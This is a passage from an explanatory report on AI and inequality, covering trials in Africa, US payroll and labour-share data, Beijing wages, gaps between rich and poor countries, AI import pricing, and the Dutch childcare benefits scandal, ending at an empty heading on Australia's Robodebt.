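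Adapting the AI to local conditions looks easier. The Nigerian prompts used familiar names and customs, and Penda instructed the model to follow Kenyan treatment guidelines. When a Kenyan owner asked how to raise money, the business assistant would suggest a chama, an informal savings group, where GPT-4 alone might have recommended venture capital. None of this required a new model. Making text-based tools useful to people who read poorly is harder, and the Sierra Leone researchers don't expect better AI alone to solve the problem.

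Human help may matter most for people who start behind. Teachers in the Nigerian programme had three days of training before it began, and De Simone and colleagues credit the combination of teachers and AI for the results. They propose comparing the programme with tutoring by teachers alone to show how much the chatbot adds. David Holtz, one of the researchers behind the Kenyan trial, told Columbia Business School that human coaches might supply the judgement that weaker business owners lack. Holtz estimates that the AI assistant costs only a few dollars per person. A coach would cost much more, so the help that weaker owners need may be the hardest to provide cheaply.

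## Payroll and national income records since 2022

Experiments can show whose work improves with AI. Economists use payroll records, household surveys and national accounts to find out who then gets hired, what they earn and who keeps the profits. They have to separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic, inflation and higher interest rates, which affected the same workers in the same years.

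### Young workers in exposed jobs

The payroll company ADP pays one in six American workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use ADP's records to compare occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, according to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job loss.

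Over the same period, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

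Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines in young people's employment are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly helps people do their work, employment has held steady or grown, especially among experienced workers. The type of knowledge a job requires also seems to matter. Employment fell among young people in occupations that rely on what textbooks and written procedures can teach, while it grew among experienced workers in occupations that rely on skills learned through practice.

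These records make the results of the office trials look less encouraging for beginners. In those trials, AI often helped novices in customer service and programming the most. But *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, lists customer service and software development among the occupations where young workers' employment fell notably while older workers' employment held steady or grew. Employers may have used these gains to manage with fewer novices.

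The 19 percent gap measures how young people's employment in exposed jobs changed relative to their employment in other jobs, not the share of their jobs that disappeared. Suppose 40 young people work in exposed jobs and 50 in other jobs. Employers then stop filling four of the exposed jobs, and the four people who would have held them take other jobs instead. Employment falls by 10 percent in the exposed jobs and rises by 8 percent in the others. The gap is 17 percent, even though all 90 people are working. The effect on inequality would depend on how much less the four now earn, which the gap doesn't measure.

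Base pay has not diverged the way employment has, but base pay data leave out bonuses and shares. They also exclude people who were never hired.

### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say that they cannot tell how much of the gap AI caused. They give several reasons for caution:

- The gap shrinks when they take education into account. Graduates hold many of the exposed jobs, so anything that made employers hire fewer graduates would look like an effect of AI. But if AI itself is the reason, this adjustment hides part of the effect.
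- Some of the trends began before many people used generative AI.
- The gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, mainly because of differences in education, health care and public administration.
- When the researchers allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the results point in the same direction but depend more on how they do the calculation.

Government records are also ambiguous. Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau found that early-career hiring fell in industries exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT's release, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that, in adjusted data, some of these trends may have started earlier.

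Higher interest rates are one rival explanation. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. According to a review by Brookings, a research institute, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they control for firms' and occupations' exposure to rate rises or leave out technology companies and computer occupations.

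SIEPR reports that, with these extra controls, the decline among entry-level workers isn't notable until 2024. This timing weakens the case that ChatGPT had an immediate effect but makes a later effect of AI more believable, because by 2024 the models were much better and more companies used them.

Remote work is harder to rule out. New employees learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home, so a company with remote staff has less reason to hire beginners. SIEPR cites evidence that hiring in occupations suited to remote work shifted towards experienced people after the pandemic, which would explain why young workers suffered and older workers did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains after they control for remote work, and they argue that remote work wouldn't naturally explain why the losses are greatest where people use AI to automate tasks. But many of the jobs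 AI can do are also jobs people can do from home, since both kinds of job usually involve a computer, so statistical controls may not fully separate the effects of AI from those of remote work.

### Graduate unemployment in summer 2026

If AI were preventing young people from finding any work, unemployment among new graduates should have risen. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education, and focused on June, July and August, when this group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

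Graduate unemployment in summer 2026 was not unusually high compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out. Including them added nearly two points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They found some evidence of a link between unemployment in 2026 and how easily people can do an occupation remotely.

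These results are compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop is not unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's comparison with 2024 and 2025 would also understate AI's effect if AI had already raised graduate unemployment in those years. The survey is much smaller than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest rise.

SIEPR reports that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. But unemployment has also risen more broadly since 2022, by 0.77 points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth.

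Employer data show little sign of large job losses from AI so far. In Census Bureau data cited by SIEPR, only 5 percent of firms report that AI has affected their employment, and as many report gains as losses. Another study found that firms adopting AI employed 10 percent more people two years later, but growing companies may be more willing to buy AI, so this doesn't show that AI created the jobs. Company layoff announcements are even weaker evidence because, as Brookings points out, a chief executive looks better blaming AI than admitting to hiring too many people after the pandemic.

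In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked data on workers' use of AI to data on their firms. SIEPR reports that AI had changed people's tasks and how they spent their time, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings. If the novices who improve most with AI were capturing the gains, their earnings should eventually rise, which had not happened in Denmark. But a study of people who use AI at work can easily miss young people who never got a job. SIEPR also mentions research that found that hiring of young people into jobs exposed to AI weakened in Britain, beginning in 2022.

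### Pay for skilled work in Beijing

The strongest claim that AI has already narrowed a wage gap comes from *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed almost 5 million online job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. Five AI models rated how exposed 1,605 occupations were to AI, and the researchers used the ratings to calculate how exposed each neighbourhood's jobs were. They then compared how advertised pay changed after ChatGPT's release in neighbourhoods that were more exposed in 2018 and in those that were less exposed.

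Pay fell by about 13 percent relative to other neighbourhoods for each standard deviation of extra exposure. Controlling for three other events, including the government's tightening of technology regulation, did not reduce the estimate. Pay in the least exposed areas held fairly steady, so the gap narrowed mainly because pay fell in the better-paid areas. The researchers suggest that AI made skilled work such as coding and data analysis easier while educated people kept crowding into the same fields. Hosseini and Lichtinger's model allows for this loss of scarcity.

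The effect may not have lasted. It fell from about 17.5 percent in 2023 to about 10 percent in 2024, when it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods had also been falling since 2021, before ChatGPT was released. In the main analysis, more and less exposed neighbourhoods had similar trends before the release, but the test for similar trends failed when the researchers used a second method.

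The finding about education is weaker still. Across the whole period, exposure was associated with higher pay where jobs required little education and lower pay where they required the most. When He and colleagues tested whether this pattern strengthened after ChatGPT's release, the result could easily have been due to chance. Some of the estimates are also hard to believe. One implies that raising a neighbourhood's educational requirements by one standard deviation would multiply its pay more than fivefold.

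Advertised pay also differs from what people earn. If firms in a business district stopped advertising senior jobs, average advertised pay there would fall even if no one took a pay cut.

He and colleagues also cite International Monetary Fund research that found workers with AI skills earn a premium, while entry-level hiring falls. The premium for a degree could therefore narrow while the gap widens between people who can use AI well and people who can't. The US payroll study also finds that women's jobs are more exposed to AI than men's on average, although it does not show that women have lost more work or pay.

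### A record low for the labour share

The gap between workers and owners has widened by the usual measure, labour's share of output. In the second quarter of 2026, workers received 52.8 percent of the value that American nonfarm businesses produced, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

Another common measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income (the total income from everything produced in the country), is lower still. It fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, putting that year on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

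The two figures differ mainly in what they cover. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure leaves out government, nonprofits and the housing services homeowners in effect provide to themselves. It also counts part of self-employed people's income as pay, by assuming they earn as much per hour as employees. The measure based on gross domestic income covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay.

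For example, suppose businesses produce 100 and pay their employees 48. The bureau's method counts another 5 of self-employed income as pay, so the labour share is 53 percent. Outside business, housing generates 10 of income but no wages, and government produces 15, of which 13 is pay. Employees in the whole economy then receive 61 out of 125, or 49 percent. Everyone's income is the same in both calculations, but the second adds housing and government and doesn't count self-employed income as pay.

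Each measure therefore needs comparing with its own past, not with the other measure. In the bureau's series, the labour share stayed between 60 and 65 percent for decades after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (*Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*, 2026). Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026), so most of the long decline happened before ChatGPT was released.

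Barr said the fall in labour's share of national income had accelerated after the pandemic and had been particularly steep in the past year. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr attributed part of the long decline to changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital, but said a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. Researchers have also proposed technology that reduces the need for workers, industries with fewer competitors and weaker bargaining power as explanations. AI could affect all three, so understanding the past decline would not be enough to predict AI's effect.

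### Why AI may have contributed little so far

A simple formula helps to explain the latest fall:

Labour share = pay per hour / (output per hour × price of output)

In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in American businesses, including farms, rose by 3.5 percent, output per hour by 2.1 percent and the price of output by 4.7 percent. Pay therefore grew more slowly than the value of what workers produced per hour, and the labour share fell by about 3 percent, or 1.7 percentage points (1.035 / (1.021 × 1.047) = 0.968).

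Output per hour outside farming grew by 2.2 percent over the year, close to its average of 2.1 percent since 1947. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, growth would probably have been unusually fast. The notable change was in pay, which rose more slowly than prices. Some of that loss may reverse if workers win raises that make up for inflation.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, also thinks the productivity gains largely predate AI. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. Daco isn't reassured, because the labour share could keep falling if a few firms continue to capture the gains.

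The return on capital for companies outside finance rose around the pandemic and remained high in early 2026, according to JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, whose findings Phillips reports. This suggests that owners really are doing better. It also suggests, like the earlier evidence, that the change began before the AI boom.

AI could still have lowered the labour share without replacing any workers. If companies pay high prices for AI chips and cloud computing, the sellers' profits rise even when the buyers keep all their staff. According to Roytburg, corporate profit margins reached a record 14.9 percent of gross domestic product in the second quarter, but that figure doesn't separate AI companies from the rest. Much of the hardware comes from abroad, so some of the wages and profits from making it go to people in other countries. Net imports of large computers, the category that includes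 AI servers, reached an annual rate of about $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023.

The records don't show that full automation is under way. But labour's share of income is low, so owners were already receiving an unusually large share before full automation could begin.

### Who gained from the share boom

Rising share prices can widen the wealth gap well before AI changes anyone's wages. The Federal Reserve's 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances, published in October 2026, found that the wealthiest tenth of American households held nearly three quarters of all wealth, while the poorer half held about 2 percent. The richest 1 percent held about a third, worth nearly $60 trillion, according to EconoTimes. A household needed $16.3 million to be in that group, about 76 times the median household's $215,000.

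The clearest change is among the 400 richest people, who held roughly 4 percent of the country's wealth, up from 3 percent in 2022. Total wealth is about $180 trillion, so one percentage point is worth around $1.8 trillion, or an average of $4.5 billion for each of them. Barr called the estimate rough because it combines the survey with a list from Forbes magazine. It also doesn't measure how much of the increase came from AI companies, though Barr cited research showing that returns on business ownership had widened the wealth gap over decades.

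Comparisons between different sources can exaggerate or hide such changes. In a July speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Barr put the top tenth's share of wealth at 59 percent. The difference from three quarters is too large to be a few months' growth, so it must come mostly from how the sources measure wealth.

Neither figure shows who owns shares in AI companies specifically. In the new survey, households between the middle and the top tenth hold 17 percent of all publicly traded shares. Trammell and Patel give only 7 percent for everyone outside the top tenth, perhaps because the sources treat shares held through funds or retirement accounts differently. By either figure, the top tenth receives most of the gain from a general rise in share prices.

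The survey predates the fall in AI-related share prices in the autumn of 2026, but an example shows how such swings affect the distribution of wealth. Suppose total wealth is 100, including 30 in shares. The richest tenth own 74, including 25 in shares, and everyone else owns 26, including 5 in shares. Share prices then rise by 50 percent and later fall by 20 percent.

| | Before the boom | At the peak | After the fall |
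|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth of the richest tenth | 74 | 86.5 | 79 |
| Wealth of everyone else | 26 | 28.5 | 27 |
| Richest tenth's share of wealth | 74% | 75.2% | 74.5% |

The richest tenth gain five times as much as everyone else during the boom and lose five times as much in the fall, but their share of wealth barely changes because they also own most other assets. The wealth of a founder with a whole fortune in one AI company would rise and fall much more. The boom and the fall therefore probably affected the ranking of the very rich more than the gap between the top tenth and other households.

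Competition will help determine whether these gains last. In the speech, Barr described two possible futures, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). AI could become a cheap commodity that small businesses can use, or a few companies and their investors could keep most of the returns. If AI becomes a commodity, the high share prices of leading AI companies could prove unjustified, and customers would receive much of what investors had expected to earn.

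## Comparisons between rich and poor countries

The payroll and wealth records come mostly from the United States, so they provide little evidence about the gap between rich and poor countries. AI could narrow that gap by giving poor countries expertise they lack, but it could also reduce foreign demand for their low-paid labour.

### Cheap expertise and cheap labour

Training enough doctors, engineers and agricultural advisers can take generations. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, AI could help developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. For example, a health worker with little training could screen medical images that previously only a specialist could read. In Bangladesh, AI imaging raised the number of patients screened each day for a complication of diabetes by nearly 40 percent. The same tool would add less in a hospital with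 plenty of specialists. It is plausible that AI helps more where specialists are scarce, although the tutoring trials found no clearly larger gains in Africa than in Britain.

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI may hurt many developing countries by reducing the need for the cheap labour and natural resources their exports depend on. If resource exporters received 20 percent of world income and better technology cut their share to 10 percent, world output would have to double for them to earn as much as before. A government can tax the winners within its own borders to compensate the losers, but nobody has the power to do this between countries.

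Cheap labour has also helped poor countries to catch up. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to poor countries having workers who could produce much more with better equipment. These countries can import machines and methods that already exist, whereas rich countries have to develop new technology to grow.

An example shows why this catch-up growth might stop. Suppose a poor country has the same technology as a rich one but a tenth as much capital per worker. In both countries, capital receives 40 percent of income and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1. The poor country then produces about 40 percent as much per worker as the rich one, but about four times as much per unit of capital. If both countries save the same fraction of their income, the poor country's capital stock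 grows about four times as fast, before depreciation.

Under full automation, output would depend only on the machines. The poor country would produce a tenth as much as the rich one, and because its stock of machines would grow no faster, that ratio would not change. Both countries might be much richer than today, but the poor one would no longer be catching up.

Natural resources would help only a few countries. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for about 5 percent of world income, so the poorest countries would not receive much more than that even if they owned all of the world's resources. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

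The two effects could arrive at different times. AI can spread expertise while production still needs people, whereas Trammell and Patel describe a world in which production no longer needs them. Korinek and Stiglitz's argument doesn't require full automation, however. Poor countries could lose part of their advantage as soon as machines become cheaper than their factory or office workers.

### Who uses AI and who has the computers

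Microsoft estimates how many working-age people use generative AI. The table's figures for 2025 come from Microsoft (2026), those for the first quarter of 2026 from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), and those for the second quarter from *微软报告* (2026) by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The Global North consists mainly of richer countries and the Global South of poorer ones.

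| | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

AI use has grown by about a quarter in both richer and poorer countries since the first half of 2025. Microsoft describes the gap between them as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed.

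AI use also varies widely among rich countries. In the second quarter, more than 70 percent of working-age people used AI in the United Arab Emirates, 64 percent in Singapore, 33 percent in the United States and 25 percent in Japan.

The gaps are larger for individual chatbots. According to the World Bank, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025. The share was about 5 percent in middle-income countries (5.8 in the richer half of the group and 4.7 in the poorer half) and 0.7 percent in the poorest countries. The gap is even wider when measured across the whole population, because a smaller share of people in poor countries are online.

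Anthropic compares each country's share of the use of its chatbot, Claude, with its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In September 2025, Anthropic gave Singapore a score of 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. On average, a working-age Singaporean therefore used Claude about 23 times as much as a working-age Nigerian. Because its population is so large, India still accounted for 5.8 percent of all Claude use that November, second only to the United States, according to an Anthropic brief on India.

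One company's records can't show how much AI a country uses. Someone who switches from Claude to a Chinese chatbot disappears from Anthropic's figures but uses just as much AI. A farmer who gets AI advice in a phone call may not appear as a user. Microsoft tries to correct for such gaps by adjusting data from its own products to account for differences such as device market share, so its figures are estimates.

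The records also don't show what people gain from using AI. A student who asks for a joke and a nurse who checks a dose may each count as one user. Anthropic finds that a country's use of Claude closely follows its average income, but this doesn't show that low income causes low use. Poorer countries also tend to have fewer programmers and slower internet connections, and chatbots may work less well in their languages.

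Surveys of businesses suggest a smaller gap. On average, about a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand use AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States, according to the World Bank. But the survey covered only formal firms with at least five employees. More than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves, so the survey missed many of the people who have the least access to AI.

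Computing power is more concentrated than AI use. The United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported computer chips and other AI equipment, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). The World Bank expects five American companies to spend about $775 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's yearly output. People elsewhere can use this computing power over the internet, but they depend on foreign companies to provide access and set prices.

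### Forecasts from the IMF and the World Bank

Georgieva (2026), managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that roughly 40 percent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI, compared with 60 percent in advanced economies. Because a smaller share of their jobs is exposed, poorer countries have less to lose from AI but also less to gain. Georgieva sees no apparent effect on overall employment yet, but in Asia and the Pacific, employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 10 percent.

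Georgieva expects AI to add perhaps half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. That would make the world economy about 5 percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise be. The estimate doesn't show how countries would divide the gain.

So far, the investment boom has mostly helped the United States and the Asian countries that supply its hardware. Seven of the ten biggest countries in AI-related trade are in the Asia-Pacific region, and the boom is bypassing most of the world, according to Fortune's *IMF chief slams' cowardice to make 'tough political choices' on AI* (2026). Still, developing countries supply about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems, so being poor doesn't rule a country out. The World Bank lists China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand as the largest suppliers among them.

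In October 2026 the IMF found that 32 countries accounted for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in April. AI is only part of the reason, because war in the Middle East had also made oil much more expensive. The IMF expects growth in emerging and developing economies to slow from 4.5 percent in 2025 to 3.7 percent in 2026, then recover to 4.4 percent in 2027, compared with about 2 percent in advanced economies in each of these years. If the forecast is right, emerging and developing economies will continue to catch up, but more slowly in 2026.

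The World Bank is more hopeful about jobs. Its *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in developing countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. It could make workers more productive in another 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7 percent in high-income countries. These shares are lower than the IMF's because the two institutions define exposure differently, so the difference doesn't show that they disagree about how many jobs will disappear.

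The World Bank's growth estimates are less encouraging for equality between countries. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. Developing countries still grow faster than advanced ones, but the difference shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. If those rates continued, the ratio between rich and developing countries' output would take about 56 years to halve, instead of about 25 without AI.

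AI's effect on inequality between countries depends partly on how widely people use it. The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in poorer ones, and attributes about two thirds of the difference to wider adoption and the rest to the kinds of work people do. Cheaper access could therefore narrow the difference considerably, but AI chatbots would still be less useful in countries where more people work in farming and fewer in office jobs such as accounting.

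A United Nations panel warned in July 2026 that AI's rapid spread could worsen global inequality (*Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, Irish Examiner, 2026).

### Service exports from India and the Philippines

India and the Philippines have created many jobs by doing office work for companies in richer countries. Workers there answer customers' calls, process data and, especially in India, write software. AI can do much of this work, so these industries offer an early test of whether AI will undercut cheap labour.

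The clearest warning comes from freelance work. The World Bank reports that the number of jobs outsourced to developing countries on one large online platform fell by 39 percent in 2025, with the greatest fall in occupations that AI can easily replace. But online freelancers on short jobs may lose work sooner than employees of a call centre with a long contract, so this figure is a poor guide to the whole outsourcing industry.

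In India, generative AI reduced monthly advertisements for the white-collar jobs most open to automation, and beginners were affected most. American payroll records show a similar pattern. Yet across developing countries as a whole, employment has risen in the sectors most exposed to AI. The World Bank also cites studies that suggest AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive, and others that find no measurable effect.

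Exports and jobs need to be measured separately because exports can rise while jobs fall. Suppose AI doubles the number of calls each call-centre worker can handle. Competition then cuts the price of a call by 30 percent, and foreign clients buy 60 percent more calls. The industry's revenue rises by 12 percent, but it needs 20 percent fewer workers. Employment would grow only if the number of calls more than doubled. Any payments the call centres made to foreign AI companies would also reduce the country's gain from the exports.

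Demand might not grow much. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), Susan Athey of Stanford and Fiona Scott Morton of Yale point out that an exporter can normally sell more when it becomes more productive, but if the whole world adopts AI, prices may fall everywhere. They suggest that call-centre outsourcing may shrink significantly. Clients could also buy the AI directly and stop outsourcing.

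AI also creates new export work, but some of it pays badly. In 2023, Kenyans who labelled data to train leading AI models earned as little as $1.32 to $2.00 an hour, compared with a legal minimum of about $1.20. Lena Simet (2026), in *AI Has a Labor Problem*, argues that the experience of people who find work through online platforms is a reason to doubt the World Bank's optimism unless governments regulate strongly.

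### What happens when a country imports AI

A country that uses AI widely can still lose most of the gain to the foreign company that sells the technology. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, firms buy AI from a foreign supplier and stop employing one group of workers. These workers crowd into other jobs, where their pay falls. The supplier's price determines how much of the benefit stays in the country.

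Suppose a country's firms pay clerks 100 a year, and a foreign company offers AI that does the same work. The clerks find other jobs that pay 60. Competition forces the firms to pass on any savings to their customers.

| Yearly fee for AI | 10 | 30 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' gain | 90 | 70 | 40 | 20 |
| Clerks' loss | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Country's net gain | 50 | 30 | 0 | −20 |

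The supplier can normally charge no more than 60, because firms could instead hire clerks at their new, lower wage. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically charges as much as this kind of limit allows, in which case the country in the example gains nothing.

The fee could reach 80 if firms had closed their clerical departments and would have to spend another 20 to rebuild them. The country would then be poorer than before AI, even though every firm would still be choosing the cheaper option. Athey and Scott Morton list this loss of skills as a separate risk because it also weakens a country's bargaining position with the supplier.

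The clerks lose 40 in wages when AI replaces them, and if the supplier later raises its fee, they also pay more for what they buy. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm". The clerks' old jobs don't come back as long as the AI remains cheaper than rehiring them.

A supplier can also charge each firm a fixed fee for access, on top of a fee for use. Fewer firms can then afford to operate, and customers have less choice. Athey and Scott Morton combine the effects in a formula:

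Welfare with AI / welfare without AI = (unit cost without AI / unit cost with AI)^a × (F / (F + access fee))^(a/(s − 1)) × (income with AI / income without AI)

Here a is the share of spending that goes to the industry using AI, F is each firm's fixed cost apart from the AI access fee, and s measures how readily customers switch between firms' products. Suppose a is 0.5, s is 3 and AI halves the unit cost. Without an access fee or a change in national income, welfare rises by 41 percent. If the access fee equals F and national income falls by 10 percent, welfare rises by only 7 percent. With the same fee and a 20 percent fall in income, welfare falls by 5 percent.

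A government that limits only one of the fees may achieve little, because the supplier can raise the other. Athey and Scott Morton therefore recommend either competition or limits on both fees, along with helping displaced workers find productive jobs.

The model probably overstates the problem today because it assumes a single supplier. Several companies now compete, and the World Bank reports that advanced language models have become much cheaper to use. But a price war can end, and a small country may have fewer suppliers than the world as a whole, because not every company will adapt its products to a small market.

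### Choices open to poorer countries now

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable computers, may be the cheapest protection against a powerful supplier. A firm that can switch to one won't pay much more for another product of similar quality. This argument is based on ordinary price competition, not on a study comparing countries that did and didn't use open models.

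There is better evidence that free or small models can be useful. The World Bank describes Nuru, which runs offline on a phone and diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers did. SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, sometimes outperforms the largest global models in those languages. But companies may not keep giving good models away, and the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020.

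The case for collecting local data is stronger, because researchers have seen what happens without it:

- A British model for assessing patients with suspected COVID-19 became much less accurate when researchers tested it on data from Vietnam.
- A tool for screening diabetics' eyes rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the clinics' lighting differed from the lighting in its training images.
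- In Nigeria, an AI tool recommended too many laboratory tests because it had learned the medical habits of rich countries.

AI use may also grow as models get better at local languages. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to models' improvement in Asian languages. In South Korea, the share of people using AI rose from 37.1 to 40.6 percent in one quarter. Nobody has separated this effect from other causes, such as advertising or new products. Companies also have more reason to improve their models in Korean than in a language whose speakers have little money.

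Even a free model needs a computer to run on. The World Bank recommends that neighbouring countries share computing centres, since building a complete national AI industry would be extremely expensive. Sharing would spread the cost, but the centres would still need chips from a few foreign suppliers and large amounts of electricity. The argument for them is so far based on cost, as there is little evidence on whether they help local firms more than renting computers abroad.

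Poorer countries have little control over export restrictions on chips and models. The World Bank warns that the United States and China can use their control of the supply chain to limit other countries' access to AI. Buying from both reduces this risk, though their systems may not work together. Restrictions may also fail to preserve a technological lead. Athey and Scott Morton cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that it can be hard to stop other countries from quickly following. For a small importing country, the greater danger from restrictions may be fewer suppliers and higher prices.

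International funding could pay for some of the basic infrastructure that private companies neglect. Nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two thirds lack dependable internet access. The World Bank and its partners aim to bring electricity to 300 million people in the region by 2030. Georgieva recommends targeted subsidies and guarantees to attract private investment in AI infrastructure there.

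Reliability can matter as much as access. In Mali, making a mobile app for community health workers more reliable more than doubled their chances of completing the expected number of home visits. The benefits didn't depend on a more advanced AI model, so the result is a reason to spend on basic services even if forecasts about AI prove wrong.

Such funds aim to do much less than compensate poor countries for the end of catch-up growth. If full automation froze the ratio between rich and poor countries, a one-time investment in power lines would not return that ratio to its old path. Poor countries would need a continuing share of the income from capital elsewhere. Trammell and Patel think such redistribution would become more valuable than it is today, but consider it even more utopian to hope for than a global tax on capital.

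## Cases and audits of automated decisions about people

Unfair treatment may not show up in income statistics, so the evidence on automated decisions comes from public inquiries, court files and audits. It covers people who lose a job, a benefit or medical care because of software, and whether they can find out why and object.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96 percent for low-income families and a third for high-income families. From 2013 the tax authorities used a "risk classification model" to decide which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model scored each application by adding up points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Low-scoring applications went through automatically. The highest-scoring ones went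 to an official, who did not learn why the score was high, and the authorities suspended those families' payments.

Harsh rules then turned small mistakes into large debts. The authorities could reclaim the whole benefit over a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own contribution. If childcare cost €12,000 a year, a parent on the highest rate of support would owe €11,520 and one on the lowest rate €4,000. If someone they had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities also assumed that the person had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them pay in instalments.

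Officials also discriminated without the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Amnesty International describes the model as self-learning, but says it was only a small part of the scandal.

Appeals failed partly because parents couldn't find out what they had done wrong. The tax authorities refused to say which evidence was missing, often denied parents access to their files, and took two years to handle complaints. The highest administrative court also upheld the all-or-nothing repayments. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, argued that the law had never required them, and that someone who can't justify €10 shouldn't have to repay €10,000 (DutchNews.nl, *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal*, 2021). The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of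 Europe on constitutional law, found serious failings in every branch of government but thought the rule of law had eventually worked (Council of Europe, *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands*, 2021).

The government resigned in January 2021 and promised each victim at least €30,000. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the Dutch lower house, shows how slow compensation has been. By the end of 2025, the government had recognized 43,753 victims, who receive about €40,400 each on average after a full assessment. The operation had cost €6.9 billion, including just over €1.7 billion in main compensation payments. The full assessment had recognized 14,805 parents as victims after they were turned away at an initial check. Courts had set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines, and it had missed 14,083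 of them.

### Robodebt in Australia

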